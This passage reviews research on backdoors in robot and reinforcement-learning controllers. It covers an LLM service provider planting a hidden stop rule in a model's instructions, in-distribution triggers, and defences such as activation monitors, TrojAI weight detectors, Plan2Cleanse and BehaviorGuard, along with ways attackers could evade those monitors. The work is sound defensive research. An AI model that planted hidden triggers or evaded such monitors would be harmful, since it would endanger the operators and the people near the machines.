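Some robots now take their commands from a large language model. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) studied simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way out of a room. At each step, the model received a summary of the laser measurements and a record of the robot's recent moves, and replied with the next command. The attacker was the provider of the language model service, who had added a rule to the model's hidden instructions that the robot must stop after a certain sequence of three moves.

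This stretches the usual meaning of a backdoor, because the attacker plants nothing in the weights. The trigger is also unusual because it isn't an object or phrase in the robot's surroundings, so a filter for suspicious camera images or user commands won't detect it.

The team tested three language models, three robots and three rooms, with ten runs for each combination. The attack succeeded in 269 of 270 runs, and in the other the robot had left the room before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robots escaped in 240 of 270 runs. The study doesn't report how often they escaped when the instructions lacked the added rule, so it can't show whether the rule made them slightly worse at escaping.

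In these tests, the researchers inserted the trigger sequence into the record of past moves after the first twenty steps, so the robots did not perform it themselves. How often it would occur naturally is unknown. If a robot chose among six possible moves at random, a given sequence of three would begin at about one step in 216. The true rate is probably lower, because this sequence included a sidestep to the right followed by one to the left, which a robot heading for a door would seldom make.

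Obidov and colleagues tested no defence. Customers of such a service can't prune or fine-tune the model because they can't reach its weights. Access would probably not help much, because the model is following its instructions as it normally does. To stop the attack, pruning would have to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

The most direct proposed countermeasure is for the platform hosting the service to scan the hidden instructions for suspicious rules. In this attack, the rule was written in plain English. Other proposals are to watch for unusual sequences of moves and to regularly clear the robot's memory of past moves. Clearing the memory would reliably block a three-move trigger only if the memory never held more than two moves, but the robot needs that memory to avoid going round in circles.

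## Watching the neurons of a trained agent

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, looked for triggers in a policy's neuron activations, whereas the image-cleaning defence on the robot arms searches the camera picture. Their detector records the activations while the policy runs and raises an alarm when too many neurons leave their usual range. The defender needs only clean recordings to set it up. Activation clustering, by contrast, failed on the ring-road car even with all 800 trigger samples.

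The team turned to activations after finding a gap in an earlier defence that filters what the agent sees.

### Filtering observations

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who downloads a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it for a while in an environment without the trigger.

The defence treats each observation as a list of *D* numbers, *s*. From *n* clean observations, a program calculates

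Σ = (s_1 s_1ᵀ + s_2 s_2ᵀ + … + s_n s_nᵀ) / n

and finds the eigenvectors u_1 to u_D of this matrix. These are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue λ_i measures how much clean observations vary along direction u_i. The defender keeps the *d* directions with the most variation, which together form the "safe subspace". From then on, the policy sees only the part of each observation that lies in this subspace:

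P(s) = (u_1 · s) u_1 + (u_2 · s) u_2 + … + (u_d · s) u_d

If the attacker adds a trigger *f* that lies entirely in the discarded directions, P(f) is zero, so P(s + f) = P(s). The policy then acts as if the trigger weren't there, although the backdoor remains in the network.

One of the two test cases was a boxing game in which the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory. The trigger set one of these bytes to 255. That byte is always zero in normal play, so the projection resets it to zero. The other was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of tiles. Each observation consisted of four pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger was a small square in the top left corner. In both games, the agent returned to its normal score once the defender had collected enough clean observations, roughly 20,000 for Breakout.

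Bharti and colleagues also proved a guarantee. With high probability, the protected agent's expected total reward in the presence of triggers falls short of the best possible by no more than

L / (1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here *L* limits how fast the policy's output can change as the observation changes, and γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. The last term, ε, shrinks as the defender collects more clean observations. The square root accounts for the normal variation that the projection removes.

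The guarantee can be weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, but the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only if *L* times the square root is below 0.01, because otherwise the first term is at least 100. The guarantee is strongest when clean observations don't vary in the discarded directions, as with the unused byte.

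A bigger restriction is the assumption that triggers lie only in those directions. Bharti and colleagues list this assumption and the need for a clean environment as limitations.

### A missing tile in Breakout

Vyas and colleagues chose a trigger that breaks this assumption. They removed one tile from the middle of the wall in Breakout, leaving a gap that the game's rules would not produce. Because tiles often disappear in normal play, the pixels of each tile vary a lot across clean pictures, and the directions that describe those pixels belong to the safe subspace. The projection therefore kept the gap, and the agent still reacted to it.

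Using more clean observations did not help, and changing the number of directions helped only slightly, when it was above 25,000. Keeping far fewer directions might have hidden the gap, but it would also have hidden tiles that the agent needs to see.

This doesn't contradict the proof, since the trigger falls outside its assumption. A subspace contains every weighted sum of its members, so if some clean pictures show a gap on the left and others show a gap on the right, a combination of the two passes the filter even if it never occurs in the game. In-distribution triggers are such combinations. On the ring road, the controller's few inputs all vary in normal traffic, so the filter would probably have had no direction to discard.

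A later test suggests that the projection can substantially reduce an agent's performance, even against the simple triggers it was designed for. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the projection with other defences on Atari games. The table shows average scores.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, projection | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
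| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

The projection restored much of the score lost to the attack, but it cut the score in normal play by roughly half or more. Bharti and colleagues had reported full recovery on Breakout. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues gave the defence ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 observations in total. Neighbouring observations in an episode are nearly identical, and Bharti and colleagues needed about twice as many of these as of independent ones.

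The method is also slow on pictures. One projection takes about 800 million multiplications if the program stores it as a full 28,224 by 28,224 table. Playing 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes with the projection and 14 without it. Vyas and colleagues report that the defence ran for several days in their own tests, longer than it took to train the agent.

### A cross of lava

For the detector, Vyas and colleagues switched to a grid world, a simple simulation in which an agent steps from square to square. The agent has to reach a green goal square without touching lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses its path, and an extra row of three lava squares lies elsewhere. The layout changes with every episode. The agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side.

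The trigger is a cross, which forms when the extra row lines up with the river. Every square in it is ordinary lava, and the random layouts could also produce a cross, though very rarely.

The team used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, to train one clean agent and one backdoored agent on 60 million frames each. During training, they rewarded the backdoored agent for walking into the lava and penalised it for heading to the goal when a cross was present. In 1,000 episodes without a trigger, both agents reached the goal about 95% of the time.

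The team then examined 256 neurons in the network that chooses the backdoored agent's actions. They recorded 3,682 moments with the goal in view and 3,219 with the cross in view, each set from 1,000 episodes, and compared every neuron's activations with the Mann–Whitney U test. For one neuron, this test counts

U = number of pairs in which the activation with the cross exceeds the one with the goal

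over all possible pairs of one moment from each set. If the cross made no difference, *U* would be close to half the number of pairs.

Nearly all of the 256 neurons differed, when only about 13 should differ by chance at the usual threshold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with thousands of samples the test also picks up tiny differences. Moments from the same episode also resemble each other, so the samples are less independent than the test assumes. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the experiment in more detail, Vyas (2025) accepts that the sample size may explain the result.

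The sizes of the differences are better evidence. In the most affected neurons, activations stayed close to zero while the goal was in view and spread widely when the cross appeared, sometimes beyond 20. These neurons resemble the dormant ones that fine-pruning removes. The team didn't try removing them, and a neuron that is barely active near the goal may still be useful elsewhere on the map.

The comparison also lacks a control for the amount of lava in view. A cross puts more lava in front of the agent than a view of the goal usually does, so some neurons may have responded to the lava rather than the backdoor. Showing the same crosses to the clean agent could have separated these effects, but the published comparison covers only the backdoored agent.

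### Counting neurons outside their limits

The detector's limits come from 10,000 clean episodes. For each of 64 neurons, the defender sorts the recorded activations and sets a low limit that 2% of them fall below and a high limit that 2% exceed. In use, the program counts the neurons outside their limits:

count = number of neurons *j* with a_j < low_j or a_j > high_j

It flags an episode if this number exceeds a threshold. In the following hypothetical example with five neurons, the threshold is 2.

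| Neuron | Limits | Ordinary moment | Slightly unusual moment | Trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 to 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2.0 to 2.5 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 9.1 |
| 5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Outside limits | | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The threshold is necessary because even clean activations sometimes fall outside the limits. By design, each neuron's activation does so 4% of the time, so on average about 2.6 of the 64 neurons (64 × 0.04) are outside their limits at any moment.

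The team tried nine combinations of limits, cutting off 0.5%, 1% or 2% at each end, and thresholds from 1 to 80. With 64 neurons, the count at any one moment can't exceed 64, so they presumably added up the counts over an episode. Vyas gives about 50,000 steps for the 10,000 clean episodes, or five steps each, which would make the expected total for a clean episode about 13. The program can compare the running total with the threshold after every step, without waiting for the episode to end.

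With 2% cut off at each end, the best setting flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without one. The F1 score was 0.94.

The paper also reports the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen episode with a trigger gets a higher count than a randomly chosen clean one. It gives the best value as 0.96 in one place and 0.98 in another. According to the thesis, the detector with the 2% limits had an AUC of 0.96, and two other combinations reached 0.98.

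These results probably overstate the detector's performance a little, because the team picked the threshold with the best F1 score after seeing the triggered episodes, which a real defender wouldn't have. A defender could instead set the threshold from clean episodes alone, for instance at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The choice among the nine combinations hardly matters, since all of them have an AUC of at least 0.96.

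The detector makes only 128 comparisons per step, and its 128 limits take up about half a kilobyte, which would fit on almost any industrial controller.

Each limit applies to one neuron on its own, so the check can miss abnormal combinations of normal values. For example, two neurons may always be high together or low together in normal operation. If one is high while the other is low, the pair is abnormal, but both values are within their limits and the count stays at zero. In-distribution triggers cause the same problem for a check of individual sensor readings. The problem didn't matter here because the cross pushed many neurons to extreme values. It could matter on the ring road, where the backdoored car's activations may resemble those of ordinary acceleration. A distance measure that accounts for how neurons vary together would detect abnormal combinations, but it would need more computation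 and more clean data.

### When triggers are rare

The F1 score depends on how often triggers occur in the test. If half of the episodes contain one, the share of alarms that are genuine is

precision = 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.03) = 0.968

and therefore

F1 = 2 · 0.968 · 0.92 / (0.968 + 0.92) = 0.94

which matches the published score. With twice as many clean episodes as triggered ones, it would have been 0.93. So the score fits a test in which about half of the episodes held a trigger, although the thesis describes triggered observations as much rarer than clean ones.

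In a working plant or vehicle, triggers would be far rarer than that. Keeping the 92% and the 3% fixed gives these results.

| Episodes with a trigger | False alarms per true alarm | Share of alarms that are genuine | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.03 | 96.8% | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 | 23.7% | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 326 | 0.3% | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 32,609 | 0.003% | 0.00006 |

If one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger, there are about 300 false alarms for each true one. A robot that completes one task a minute, day and night, would meet a trigger about once a week and raise 43 false alarms a day. Staff would soon stop investigating them. An attacker could then try again after a failure, since a genuine alarm would look like all the others.

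To get one false alarm per true alarm at this rate, the defender would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 clean episodes. The study's 10,000 clean episodes are too few to confirm such a low rate, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be 0.03%.

A second, independent check would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it also catches 92% of triggers and wrongly flags 3% of clean episodes, and the system reacts only if both checks flag an episode. The system then catches 85% of triggers with a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, and raises about 11 false alarms for each true one. Two checks that use the same activations would often be wrong about the same episodes, so the second should use something else, such as a comparison with a conventional controller's command.

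Monitors that watch an agent's behaviour instead of its neurons also raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tested one on 10,000 moments, half from clean policies and half from backdoored ones. Against a recent attack on the game Pong, it detected 75.3% of the triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the clean ones. If one step in 10,000 were triggered, these rates would produce about 1,340 false alarms for each true one.

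### What a controller should do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human operator. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, their summary for a wider audience on Bentham's Gaze, gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car.

On the ring road, this would have been too slow. The backdoored car crashed one second after the trigger appeared. It could have avoided the collision by braking as hard as the clean controller did, but only if it had started within about 0.65 seconds. A driver who wasn't already watching the gap would be unlikely to react that fast, but an automatic fallback could if the monitor recognised the trigger almost immediately.

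The detector has more time in the grid world, because the agent can see the cross several squares before it reaches the lava. So the result doesn't show whether the detector would be quick enough for a trigger that the attacker creates at the last moment.

Yu and colleagues' monitor tracks the agent's choice of actions instead of its neurons, and they added an automatic fallback to it. After five alarms in a row, the fallback starts replacing the agent's action, half of the time, with the most common action at that point in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518. In normal play, the score was 465 with the defence and 445 without it.

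Waiting for five alarms in a row filters out brief disturbances. If false alarms came independently in 5% of steps, five in a row would start at only about one step in three million. But an unusual, harmless situation often lasts for many steps, so the real benefit is smaller. At ten decisions per second, the wait also takes nearly half a second of the 0.65 seconds that the car has.

The replacement actions are harder to transfer to physical machines because they depend on the time since the start of the episode and ignore what the agent currently sees. That may be good enough for a game that begins the same way each time, but the usual command 40 seconds into a journey is a poor guide to what a car should do in current traffic.

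*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes another response, which leaves the policy unchanged. The method searches offline for action sequences that seem to set off the backdoor, then plans new actions at run time to keep the agent away from them. The planning can work properly only if the search has found the right sequences.

For most plants and vehicles, a conventional controller is probably the better fallback. It runs quickly, engineers can test it in advance, and it responds to the current sensor readings. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends mainly on how well this controller performs. Passengers may not notice if an ordinary cruise control takes over from the neural network in 3% of journeys, but the same rate would be ruinous for a chemical reactor that shuts down at every alarm.

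Stopping is not always safe either. A car on the ring road that braked sharply after each false alarm would create the traffic waves the network is meant to prevent. An attacker might also set off alarms to force the machine into its fallback, so the fallback has to be acceptable for long periods.

The system should also save the sensor readings and activations from just before the alarm. They may contain the trigger, which an engineer can replay to the network in a simulator. Confirming the trigger makes the network easier to repair, as with the intrusion detectors.

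### Wear and new conditions

The limits reflect the machine and its surroundings during calibration. Worn tyres, sensor drift, dirty cameras and changing seasons can all alter the activations of a network that has no backdoor.

A threshold that rarely caused false alarms on a new machine could cause them constantly on an old one, even if wear shifts the neurons' activations only modestly. If each neuron's activations follow a bell curve and wear moves them all by one standard deviation, the chance that a neuron falls outside its 2% limits rises from 4% to about 14.7%, and the expected number outside their limits among 64 neurons rises from 2.6 to 9.4. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the expected number to 4.2.

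Vyas notes that the best limits and thresholds depend on the environment and the network. Yu and colleagues expect their monitor to need recalibration when conditions or policies change. Guo and Huang measured a related effect by adding random noise to the agent's observations. Their monitor stayed effective up to a noise level of 0.2 but lost much of its accuracy above that.

If a trigger appears while the defender is collecting new "clean" data for recalibration, the backdoor's activations can widen the limits, and the monitor may fail to flag them later. Recalibration is safest under controlled conditions, for example on a closed track after maintenance. A program that updates its limits continuously is convenient, but it gives an attacker a chance to shift them slowly.

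Tracking the counts over weeks would also help, because wear usually raises them gradually, while a trigger makes them jump and then fall back. This won't separate every fault from a trigger, since a cable can also fail suddenly.

### Later tests

Vyas acknowledges that the experiments used only one grid world and did not test the detector in a safety-critical application. The random layouts make that world fairly varied, and the cross appeared in more than ten positions, but the trigger always had the same shape and led to the same action. The thesis also gives only one random seed for its experiments, and results can differ a lot between training runs, as they did among the water network's backdoored detectors.

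The thesis also covers the edited Atari policies that defeated SHINE and BIRD, but Vyas reports no result for the activation detector on them. The detector's count could miss a backdoor that uses very few neurons. A defender could add a separate alarm for any neuron that was never active in the clean episodes but later becomes active.

Yu and colleagues mention the activation detector in their review of defences but note that it only detects a backdoor and does not mitigate it. They did not include it in their comparison, so their results can't show whether watching neurons works better than watching actions.

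An attacker who knows about the monitor is a harder test. The 2024 paper and the thesis don't report testing the activation detector against such an attacker, and Yu and colleagues leave this test for future work. Guo and Huang tested their behaviour monitor this way in two simulated two-player games, where the attacker adapted the planted behaviour to look normal. The backdoor did not work at poisoning rates of up to 40%. At higher rates it began to work, but the agent won fewer normal games and the monitor's score rose well above its usual level.

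That result is encouraging for run-time monitoring in general, but the monitor's designers devised the attack themselves and tried only one strategy. The result also can't be carried over directly to neurons, because many patterns of activation can lead to the same action, whereas an agent that harms its owner has to act differently at some point.

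## Searching for triggers and watching actions instead of neurons

A monitor that counts unusual activations needs access to the network's internals for as long as the machine runs. An owner can instead check the policy once before using it, or judge it only by its actions. The largest trial of checks before use was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI began in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods and results.

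### Detectors scored on hidden models

IARPA wanted software that could find a backdoor in a finished model before anyone deployed it. The test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. For each round, NIST published some labelled models for the competing teams to train their detectors on, and kept the others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without a network connection, so nobody could examine a hidden model by hand. Because a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, it could tune its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST held back a further set of models to measure this effect.

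A detector had to output the probability *p* that a model had a backdoor. The programme first scored this with the cross-entropy

−[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive, since an answer of 0.99 for a clean model costs 4.6. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, and the programme switched to the AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

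Four rounds dealt with reinforcement learning.

| Round | Task | Trigger | Models for training / test / reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (July 2023) | Cross a line of lava through its only gap | Rescaled numbers in the observation | 238 / 238 / 238 |
| Randomized LavaWorld (August 2023) | Reach the goal among randomly placed lava squares | Five lava squares in a cross | 222 / 296 / 296 |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | Remember an object and find its match | A pattern of wall colours | 48 / 48 / 48 |
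| Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | Drive to a target without hitting an obstacle | Other objects flanking or following the robot | 80 / 80 / 80 |

The test team planted these backdoors by changing the reward. In LavaWorld, an agent that reaches the goal at step *t*, out of a maximum of *T*, normally earns 1 − 0.9 · t/T, so it earns 0.82 if it uses a fifth of the allowed steps. With the trigger present, the agent earned a reward for walking into lava instead. An attacker could produce the LavaWorld trigger only by tampering with the signal between the sensors and the network. The other three triggers are in-distribution.

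Randomized LavaWorld closely resembles the grid world in which Vyas and colleagues, who worked at the Alan Turing Institute, tested their activation detector. Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that the institute had used the programme's data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning agents.

Safety Gymnasium comes closest to a real vehicle. A simulated robot with two driven wheels senses its surroundings with a laser scanner while several cubes move at random. If the cubes are in certain positions relative to the robot, it drives at the obstacle. As on the ring road, somebody nearby can trigger the backdoor just by moving in a particular way.

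### Finding a backdoor in the weights

Several teams never ran the suspect policy at all. One method, from a team at ICSI, calculates statistics for the weights in each layer, such as the average, the extremes and the singular values. It then trains a classifier on the labelled models to recognise the statistics of a backdoored network. Another method uses the weights themselves as features. It picks the ones that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, up to 1,000 in total, and combines them in a logistic regression:

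p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where *x* is the list of selected weights from the suspect model, and *w* and *b* come from training on the labelled models.

An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network does, and this scrambles any list of the network's weights. A team from the research institute SRI International therefore built a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the neurons' order. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the cross-entropy.

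| Method | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.95 / 0.23 |
| Logistic regression on the weights | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| Order-independent classifier | 0.98 / 0.20 | – |
| Best rival of the logistic regression | 1.0 / 0.07 | 1.0 / 0.06 |

These are very good scores for methods that work without access to a trigger. The methods are also fast. The weight statistics took about 10 minutes for all the models in the first round and 17 minutes in the second.

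The logistic regression ranked the Randomized LavaWorld models fairly well, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, so its probabilities were no better than answering 0.5 every time. Although the programme switched to AUC, cross-entropy still matters because a buyer with only one policy has nothing to rank it against and needs a reliable probability that it has a backdoor.

SRI's team also looked for anomalies in attributions, which measure how much each part of an input contributes to the output. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by team member Manoj Acharya and colleagues, presents a detector for reinforcement-learning agents. According to Yu and colleagues, the detector looks for discrepancies in how a policy evaluates its observations. A classifier then uses these discrepancies to estimate the probability that the agent has a backdoor. The comparison with the perfect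 score on Randomized LavaWorld doesn't name the team that achieved it, so it isn't clear whether attribution analysis produced that score.

The scores for the weight statistics and the logistic regression come only from the lava worlds, so they don't show how well these methods would work on the wheeled robot, whose trigger and continuous commands are much more like a vehicle's. TrojAI tested backdoor removal only on image classifiers and language models, so it has no results on repairing a policy. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem in general.

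### Why few owners can use reference models

All the detectors described above learn from labelled examples, 238 in the first lava world and 222 in the second, but a plant or vehicle owner usually has only one policy. Training a reference set of 222 agents would take about 13 billion frames, at the 60 million that Vyas and colleagues used for each of their grid-world agents. The owner would also have to insert backdoors in half of them, which might not resemble the real one. An owner with enough computing power to do this could instead train one clean agent to replace the suspect policy.

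The approach makes more sense for a testing laboratory or a manufacturer that receives many models of the same design. It may also need fewer examples than TrojAI supplied. On small image classifiers with three or five layers, the logistic regression reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 reference models, after the team sorted each layer's weights by size. The AUC reached up to 0.99 when the hidden models had a different trigger from the reference models. On Randomized LavaWorld, however, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.87.

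TrojAI itself moved towards smaller reference sets. When the Randomized LavaWorld round opened, Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that teams would initially get a single example model, with more to follow in stages. The scores in the table come from the full set of 222 models.

Larger networks are harder to check this way, probably because they can spread a backdoor over many small changes. In an image test with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse uses, as arguably the most successful in the programme, especially for larger models. It takes far more computing than reading the weights, and a trigger made of another agent's movements requires a different kind of search from a patch in an image.

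### Plan2Cleanse: searching for moves that make the agent fail

*Plan2Cleanse* treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. The defender puts the suspect policy in a simulator, takes control of an opponent or of another device, and looks for the moves that hurt the policy most. If r_t is the policy's reward at step *t*, the search tries to maximise

−(r_1 + γ · r_2 + γ² · r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) · r_T)

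where γ discounts later rewards and *T* is the length of the sequence.

The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and extends the promising branches. Joint movements can take any value within a range, so the program can't try them all. It either picks a new move at random or picks one that lies closer to the best move found so far than to any other move it has tried. It then simulates the result and updates the value of each earlier move:

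Q(s_t, a_t) = −r_t + γ · (the highest Q found for the next step)

Suppose an opponent's first move leaves the policy with a reward of 1, but the best continuation has a value of 20, and γ is 0.9. The first move is worth −1 + 0.9 · 20 = 17, so the search keeps it even though it does no immediate harm. Acero, which searched the classical car controllers one step at a time, would probably have dropped this move.

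The team tested the search on simulated ants and humanoids that compete to reach a goal, and on a controller for a mobile phone network that assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. They trained ten backdoored policies for each environment. In the network, a single malicious phone triggers the backdoor through the signals it sends. The team compared the search mainly with PolicyCleanse, which trains a second agent to provoke failures and then fine-tunes the policy. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

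| Policy | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, backdoor that nearly always responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor that sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor that rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant, so the ant test is easier than it looks. Planning has the clearest advantage on the backdoor that rarely responds. A defender could run the search several times, but this helps less if some policies are harder to search than others.

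A policy without a backdoor can also lose to a clever opponent, so a search for failures might raise false alarms. The team ran the same search on policies without backdoors and found no valid triggers. This result depends on how the defender defines failure, which differs between tasks. Failure meant a fall for the humanoid and, for the ant, an unusually large loss of reward compared with 500 random sequences.

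The search needed 46 simulated steps per trigger on the humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse, and 384 on the ant, compared with 1,296.

### Planning around the trigger

While the policy is running, a program compares each of the opponent's moves with the triggers found earlier. If a move is close to a trigger, the program simulates several hundred short sequences of actions from the current state, starting with the policy's own actions plus small random changes. It then carries out the first action of the sequence with the best result. Otherwise the policy acts as usual.

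On the humanoid, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, while fine-tuning with PolicyCleanse reached only 39.7%. A policy without a backdoor won just 47.0%, so part of the improvement probably comes from the planning, which would also help an agent without a backdoor. On the ant, fine-tuning worked better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%. In the phone network, the average data rate returned to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second for the two less responsive backdoors, close to the 12.1 of a controller without a backdoor.

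Planning takes much more computation than counting activations. One decision in the phone network took 50 simulated steps and 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for a control loop that allows between 10 milliseconds and one second. A decision for the humanoid took 2,000 simulated steps, or 2,500 according to the settings listed elsewhere in the paper. Even at the same speed per step, 2,000 steps would take about a second, and the backdoored car on the ring road crashed within that time.

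The defender needs no access to the weights and no clean data, so the method could work on a policy sealed inside a device. However, it needs a simulator accurate enough for both the search and the replanning, and a supplier who planted a backdoor may also provide the simulator. At run time, the system must also recognise what the other agent is doing. The opponent's exact move is available in a simulator, but a car has to estimate it from sensor data.

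### BehaviorGuard: measuring how unusual an action is

BehaviorGuard, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, needs no search and no simulator in operation. At each step, many policies calculate a probability for every available action before choosing one. During clean runs, the defender records the average μ_k and the standard deviation σ_k of the probability for each action *k*. The monitor then calculates a drift score:

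drift = ½ · Σ ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

Suppose an agent can go left, right or straight on, with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 at one step, the drift is 0.25. If a trigger changes them to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the drift is 37.75. The monitor raises an alarm when the drift exceeds the 95th percentile for clean steps. After several alarms in a row, the agent falls back on typical clean actions.

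Yu and colleagues also use drift to judge a policy over a whole run, by combining the average drift with the share of steps that have rare values. They argue that a backdoor shifts the action probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. To detect that shift, the defender needs clean runs from a policy without a backdoor as a baseline. In their scenario, however, the defender has only the suspect policy, whose runs already include the shift.

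The shift is not always in the same direction either. In the Atari game Breakout, backdoored policies had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones, but in sumo matches between simulated humanoids, their scores were unusually concentrated. For competitive games, the method therefore also measures how quickly the distribution of scores changes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the full method detected 88% to 92% of attacks in three such games, compared with 45% to 52% without this extra measure.

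That is similar to the activation detector's 92% at a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the agents and triggers differ too much for the numbers to show which method is better.

The monitor adds little running time during operation. On a powerful graphics card, a thousand Atari episodes took 16.2 minutes with it and 13.8 minutes without it. Calibration took another 18.8 minutes.

### Comparisons with retraining and a neuron-level defence

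Neither paper compared its method with fine-pruning or with the activation detector. The closest neuron-level method is BIRD, which looks for the trigger and retrains the policy, as SHINE does, but targets the neurons that respond to the trigger. This table shows Yu and colleagues' results with the trigger present, as average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the competitive games.

| Task | Clean level | No defence | Plain retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
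|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 309 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 752 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

BIRD restored most of the lost performance in every task, but always less than BehaviorGuard did. SHINE did best on the two Atari games, where the trigger is a small patch in the picture that it can reconstruct accurately. It lost this advantage in the competitive games, where the trigger is a series of moves. Preparing and running the defences took 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard, 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

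The gap widened with attacks designed to be harder to recognise. Yu and colleagues measured the recovery as

recovery = (defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score)

so 1 means a full return to the clean level. BIRD's recovery was 0.88 for ordinary attacks and 0.64 for attacks that keep the change in reward within limits. When a patch moved through the four corners of the picture in successive steps, it was 0.74. BehaviorGuard stayed at 0.98 or above in all three cases. This is evidence against relying on a reconstructed trigger more than against looking at neurons. The activation detector doesn't reconstruct anything, so it may not share BIRD's weakness.

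BIRD came closer to the other defences in the tests of *Plan2Cleanse* on Atari games. With a trigger present, the average result in a one-point version of Pong was 0.96 for BIRD, 0.95 for Plan2Cleanse and 0.97 for the projection by Bharti and colleagues, compared with 0.03 without a defence. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the task, didn't help. The projection kept 94% of the normal score in Breakout in these tests, but lost more than half in the test by Yu and colleagues.

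This comparison may be flawed, however. The scores for BIRD and the projection are identical with and without the trigger in both games, including the error margins, and separate measurements would rarely agree so closely. *Plan2Cleanse* also reports leaving out SHINE because the team could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even with help from that paper's first author.

Plan2Cleanse's average result in Pong fell as the trigger grew, from 0.99 with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels to 0.95 with 4 by 4 and 0.75 with 5 by 5.

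### What an action can reveal, and when

An action monitor suits owners who can't inspect the neurons, but BehaviorGuard still needs the probability of every action, which a sealed controller that outputs only its final command doesn't provide.

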